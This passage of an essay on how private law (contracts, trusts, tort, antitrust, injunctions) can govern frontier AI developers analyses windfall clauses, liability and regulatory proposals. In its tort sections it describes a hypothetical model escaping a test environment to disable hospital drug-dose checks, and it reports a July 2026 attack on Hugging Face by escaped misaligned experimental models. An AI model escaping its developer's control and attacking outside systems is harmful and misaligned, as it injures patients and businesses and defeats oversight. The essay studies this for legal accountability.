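The developer might avoid paying by moving profits to a related company that never signed, or by spending the money before it counts as profit. The second could easily happen without bad faith. Rijo reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an operating loss, partly because it was buying so much computing power. A fast-growing developer could change the world economy for years before it owed anything. Enforcing the clause would also require a party able to sue, such as a foundation that had signed the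 contract. That foundation would face a company that earned as much as a large country's economy produces and could afford to litigate for decades.

Anthropic has chosen to give shares instead. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the first contribution at 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23. If the baseline is the offer price of $83, as TechCrunch reported, the board could next add shares when the share price reaches about $124.50.

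The fund already holds shares, which avoid the problem of defining profit. But the board can choose whether to make the increases, whereas a windfall clause would require them. The fund is also a company wholly owned by Anthropic rather than a charity, so no attorney general supervises it as a charity, and Anthropic can change how the money is spent unless the fund's governing documents prevent it. Anthropic says this form gives it more flexibility, for instance to make direct payments to people whose jobs AI has displaced. It has said it will disclose more about the fund's governance.

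The seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their own equity, worth about $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's prospectus describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A charity can sometimes enforce a donor's promise, for example if it began building a hospital because of the pledge. But the founders have not said which charities will get the money, so no charity could reasonably claim to have relied on their pledges.

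The company's promise to match its employees' donations looks firmer. Anthropic gives three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for every share that newer employees pledge. An employee who gives up shares to get the match has provided something in return, so she may have a contract, depending on the plan's terms. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that Anthropic would owe about $53 billion in matching shares, at a share price of $95.

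OpenAI's former caps on its investors' returns were close to a windfall clause. Because the caps were legal rights, OpenAI had to negotiate to remove them in 2025, in a deal that also gave the nonprofit shares and a warrant. By contrast, Anthropic's founders could withdraw their pledges without compensating anyone.

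## What private law cannot reach

Contracts, trusts and fiduciary duties all depend on a relationship that exists before any harm occurs. Most people a powerful model could injure have no such relationship with its developer, and their position is weakest when the developer has never released the model.

### Injured by a model nobody sold

Suppose a developer keeps its newest model for its own research. The model escapes from a test environment into a hospital's network and disables the software that checks drug doses. A patient receives ten times the right dose and suffers lasting brain damage. The model also enters a small clinic's database, and the clinic spends $200,000 confirming that the model changed nothing.

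The patient has no contract with the developer, though this also means no terms of use cap what she can claim. If a trust holds the developer's voting shares, she cannot enforce the trust. If a charity controls the developer, she must leave enforcement to the attorney general. The directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Even a duty of loyalty to users would not help her, because she never used the model. The clinic is in the same position.

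That leaves tort law, and mostly negligence. Product liability lets people sue the makers of defective goods, sometimes without proving carelessness, but Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that it covers only products that someone has sold or distributed. Negligence isn't limited in this way, because anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court applied this duty to an organisation that held anthrax, saying it should have guarded the anthrax against theft by someone who might use it to kill. A developer that keeps a dangerous model on its servers is in a comparable position.

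Experimental models of this kind carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan describes this as the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from internal use at a leading developer and causing trouble outside.

### What the patient and the clinic would have to prove

The patient's injury is physical, so she could easily show that the developer owed her a duty of care. She would then have to prove that it was careless, which normally takes expert witnesses. Many of the independent experts used to work for the big developers, may still own shares in them, or rely on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore wants judges to let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone if the model did something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a human did it. Courts already allow a similar inference when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside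 a patient.

An injured person would also have to show that better precautions would have prevented the injury. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this will defeat many claims, because nobody can trace what happens inside a model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is plain. In a 1962 case, a sailor fell off a ship at sea. Nobody had seen him for over five hours, and the captain did not turn back to look for him. A search might not have saved him, but the court made the defendant pay in full.

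The developer might answer that nobody could have predicted the escape. Weil thinks negligence law fails here because a court cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken. He prefers strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless. Ramakrishnan thinks running the model at all can be careless if the developer knew that a serious risk remained. Lord Reid, a judge in Britain's highest court, made the same point in a 1951 case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, when he said that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without substantial risk. That seems right in principle, although a jury might hesitate to call a whole line of research unreasonable when every leading developer pursues it.

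The clinic has a weaker case because it lost only money. Negligence law covers purely financial loss in only a few situations, and Ramakrishnan uses a similar example to show this gap. The proposed solution is for judges to widen the developer's duty by borrowing from other laws, such as the federal statute against computer hacking. New York's highest court did something similar in 2023 when it let the victims of a bank employee's fraud sue the bank for careless supervision, because the bank knew or should have known that he might commit fraud.

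Ramakrishnan finds another possible basis in the voluntary safety commitments that developers have made to governments. Governments sought these commitments partly to protect potential victims, and may have held back from regulating because of them. If a court accepted this argument, the commitments would help strangers to sue even though nobody can enforce them as contracts. As the law stands, the clinic would probably have to bear its own costs.

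### Harm too large to pay for

A large developer could compensate one patient, but if the same model had disabled dose checks in a thousand hospitals, the claims might exceed everything the company owned. Because the developer can't lose more than it owns, it also has less reason to be careful beforehand. Ramakrishnan gives figures for a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures. The first multiplies the risk by the total harm, and the second multiplies it by the $5 billion that the developer could lose.

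| Safety programme | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is well worth its cost to society, since it costs $190 million more than the basic one and prevents $1.8 billion of expected harm. But under strict liability, choosing it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $45 million. The advanced programme would cost $40 million more than the basic one and reduce that liability by only $25 million. A developer that cared only about money would therefore choose the basic programme.

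Negligence works somewhat better because a careful developer owes nothing. If juries accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer could spend an extra $40 million and avoid the $50 million expected loss. But if juries insisted on the comprehensive programme, being careless would still be cheaper. The largest developers are much richer than the one in this example. Anthropic might be able to pay for a $200 billion disaster, but not for one that cost $5 trillion.

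The threat of ruin can also make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a claim it can't pay might race to build a model profitable enough to save it before the court rules. It would have little left to lose if the new model caused a second disaster.

### Orders that a judge can supervise

If a harm would be too large for any company to pay for, a court order that prevents it is worth far more than damages. Courts can issue emergency orders within days, but someone has to know about the danger and ask for one. Full cases are much slower. Musk's federal case against OpenAI took 21 months to reach a verdict, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days.

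Judges are also wary of orders that they would have to keep supervising. A company that disobeys an injunction can face heavy fines, so the order has to specify exactly what the company must do. An order not to release a model before March is clear enough, but an order to train it safely would send the parties back to court every time they disagreed about a test. In 1997 Britain's highest court refused to order the Safeway chain to keep a loss-making supermarket open, even though its lease required it to. One reason was that the parties might keep returning to court to argue about whether Safeway was running the shop properly, which is much easier to judge than whether a developer is training a foundation model properly.

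American courts may refuse to issue an order that would need too much supervision, but they have sometimes taken on such supervision. Judges have overseen prison and school reforms for years with the help of outside experts. After the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, three technical experts with access to the company's source code monitored whether it complied with the settlement. A court could appoint similar monitors for an AI developer. It would probably be more willing to do so if a government asked than if a single customer did, and after a breach had been proven rather than before.

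### Breaches that nobody sees

A person can sue only if she finds out who harmed her. In the hospital example, investigators might trace the attack to a rented server and never learn whose model was behind it. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, contrasts AI with cars and medical devices, which researchers can buy, take apart and test. Trade secret law and employees' confidentiality agreements protect the most advanced models. Outsiders cannot buy access to a model that a company keeps for its own use.

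Like a shareholder, a victim usually needs a plausible case before she can demand the company's documents. The prospect of being sued also gives developers a reason not to look for problems, because investigating a danger creates evidence that they knew about it. A jury can award punitive damages, on top of compensation, against a company that knowingly ignored a serious risk.

The need to prove causation can even give developers an incentive to release a model's weights, which is riskier than offering the model through an online service. When a criminal uses a model through the developer's service, the developer may have a record of it. If he downloads the weights and runs the model himself, his victims may never be able to show which model he used. Ramakrishnan finds these incentives especially troubling in AI because society depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks.

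Legislatures could reduce the problem by adding damages when a developer has failed to look for harm, disclose it or hire independent evaluators. They could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan doubts that these measures would be enough. In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan suggested that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law should be used instead. By 2026, with dangerous capabilities emerging, Ramakrishnan was calling for independent parties with the legal power to check developers' precautions before harm occurs.

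### Agreements between rivals to slow down

*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that some heads of leading AI companies have said they favour slowing development so that safety work can catch up. Any one company can pause alone without a problem under competition law (antitrust law in the US). But if two rivals agree to pause together, they are agreeing to hold back products that customers want, and competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements.

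Good intentions do not excuse an agreement that unlawfully restricts competition. In the 1970s an American engineers' association banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because Congress had already chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception. Developers who agreed to pause AI development could argue that the danger from AI is far greater, but that is the same kind of argument.

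Even if the government decided not to prosecute developers for agreeing to pause training, customers who had lost money could still sue them for three times their losses. Courts also refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so a developer that kept to the pause could not sue one that secretly went on training, and the agreement would be weakest when one side had the most to gain by cheating.

Cooperation short of a halt carries some risk too. Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers who share safety information directly with each other could break antitrust law, and suggests that they use a government or private intermediary. Developers have more freedom to agree on a common test than on a halt, because courts usually weigh the benefits of a technical standard against its harm to competition. Developers may also lobby together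 for a law that slows everyone down.

### Developers beyond a court's reach

The trust comes from English law, and many countries with other legal traditions have no close equivalent. Germany uses foundations, which are legal persons with a purpose but no owners. A public authority supervises them, much as an attorney general supervises an American charity, so a developer that put its voting shares in a foundation would have less choice over who enforces the purpose. At the engineering company Bosch, the charitable body that owns about 94% of the shares is called a foundation but is legally a limited company. A separate body holds nearly all the votes, and the charitable body has none. A German AI developer could copy this structure, which would resemble Anthropic's and would lack the public supervision that a true foundation brings.

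China has had a trust statute since 2001, so a developer such as DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, could in principle set up a trust under Chinese law. Outsiders would have more trouble enforcing obligations against the developer. If the model that attacked the American hospital had belonged to a Chinese company with no business in the United States, the patient might not persuade an American court that it had power to hear the case. If she won, she would need a Chinese court to collect the money. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments, including a California one in 2017, but they would almost certainly not enforce an American order to stop training a model.

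Contracts are easier to enforce across borders if the parties agree to arbitration. More than 170 countries, including China, have joined a 1958 treaty under which their courts generally enforce foreign arbitration awards. An American bank that licensed a Chinese model could agree to arbitrate in Singapore and then pursue the developer's assets in Hangzhou. This would not help the patient, who had no contract and therefore no arbitration clause.

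### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies in a California court in San Francisco, asking it to protect the public from AI development in general. The nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves.

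EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want the judge to bar the defendants from developing or deploying more capable systems. They also want to stop AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems.

Much of the evidence plaintiffs use against AI developers comes from the companies themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% risk that AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors, two days earlier, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law encourages companies to be candid about such risks, but their lawyers may now advise them to say less.

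The suit avoids several of the usual limits. The nonprofits need no contract with the defendants, and because they want an injunction, the companies' ability to pay for a catastrophe doesn't matter. But private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits' best argument on this point probably rests on a 2023 ruling in which California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue a health insurer because the association had spent staff time countering the insurer's policy. To rely on that ruling, the nonprofits would have to show that they spent resources responding to the AI companies, not counting the cost of the lawsuit.

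They would also have to persuade the judge to decide the question. California courts sometimes decline unfair-competition claims that would require them to set complicated economic policy, as an appeals court did in 2001 in a dispute over health-care payments. Here the judge would have to define "more capable" and then supervise five rival developers, while companies outside the case carried on. The judge might also prefer to wait for Congress to act, since Swenson notes that the Democrats who had just won control of it were stressing the need to regulate AI.

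A complete halt therefore looks very unlikely. A narrower order, such as one against testing dangerous models without proper isolation, seems more realistic. Bot Mutiny reported on November 13 that no defendant had filed a response. No ruling had been reported by early December.

### Joining private law to public authority

Some proposals would have private organisations, with public backing, supervise developers day to day. Under Ball's plan, the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to join would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. The certifiers would compete on cost and methods, and the plan includes safeguards against their competing to be the most lenient.

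Ball would rather regulate companies than individual models, because developers now change their models almost every week. This approach can cover models that a company uses only internally, so a certifier could have inspected the test environment before the model escaped and attacked the hospital. If the model escaped anyway, the patient could still sue, since the developer's protection from lawsuits covers only misuse by customers. But if a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack the hospital, the patient would lose her claim against the developer. For people like her, giving up that claim in exchange for certification is worthwhile only if certification prevents more attacks than the threat of lawsuits would have.

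It is also unclear which developers would join Ball's scheme. Courts have not yet settled how far developers are liable for misuse, and a developer that expects to win such cases has little reason to accept inspections to avoid them. The companies that joined might be those that were already careful. Joining would become more attractive if courts began holding developers liable, so the scheme depends on tort law having some force.

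Hadfield would start with compulsory registration, an idea that she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly put forward in 2023. To deploy an advanced model in a country, a developer would have to tell the government about the model's size, its training data, the tests the developer had run and any known risks. The model would not have to pass any test, and the government would keep the information confidential. The aim is to let officials see what companies are building before deciding how to regulate it.

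Business customers would help enforce the scheme because they would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, just as employers can face penalties for failing to check that a new employee has the right to work. A foreign developer would therefore have to register to sell to American businesses, even if no American court could order it to do anything. The government could also suspend a model's registration, and customers would then have to stop using it. This would be much faster than a lawsuit and would not need a judge to supervise training.

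But if a developer keeps a model to itself, no customers will check whether the model is registered. To cover the model in the hospital example, the law would also have to require registration before internal use, and officials would need another way to find developers that didn't comply.

Hadfield also proposes regulatory markets, in which private companies would develop and supply methods of overseeing AI. Ball's competing certifiers are one version of this. Private firms can probably hire technical experts and change their methods faster than a government agency can. But they may come to depend on the developers they oversee, as independent evaluators already do for access. The public authority supervising these firms would therefore need enough expertise to notice when one is too lenient.

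### What private law still offers

None of these schemes existed when the models attacked Hugging Face. Swenson reports that President Trump has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves and that Congress has not regulated the technology. But negligence law already applied to the attack, without a new statute on escaping models.

Judges can also adapt private law as cases arise. Modern product liability grew out of the idea that sellers implicitly promise customers that their goods are sound, and courts later extended its protection to bystanders who had bought nothing. They could establish a duty of care for AI developers in a similar way. The process is slow and requires somebody to be hurt first, but judges don't have to define every danger in advance, which is useful when even the developers can't predict what their models will do.

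Like Musk's case, lawsuits over injuries can reveal allegations a regulator might miss. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI cut planned safety testing from months to one week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan would keep tort law as a backstop even after governments regulate AI, because AI companies hold much of the expertise, and regulators may therefore defer to them or fail to understand them.

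Private law can also impose stricter duties than a legislature is willing to, if a company consents. OpenAI's charter requires the company's directors to ignore profit when they decide whether a model is safe, which no statute requires of an AI developer's directors.
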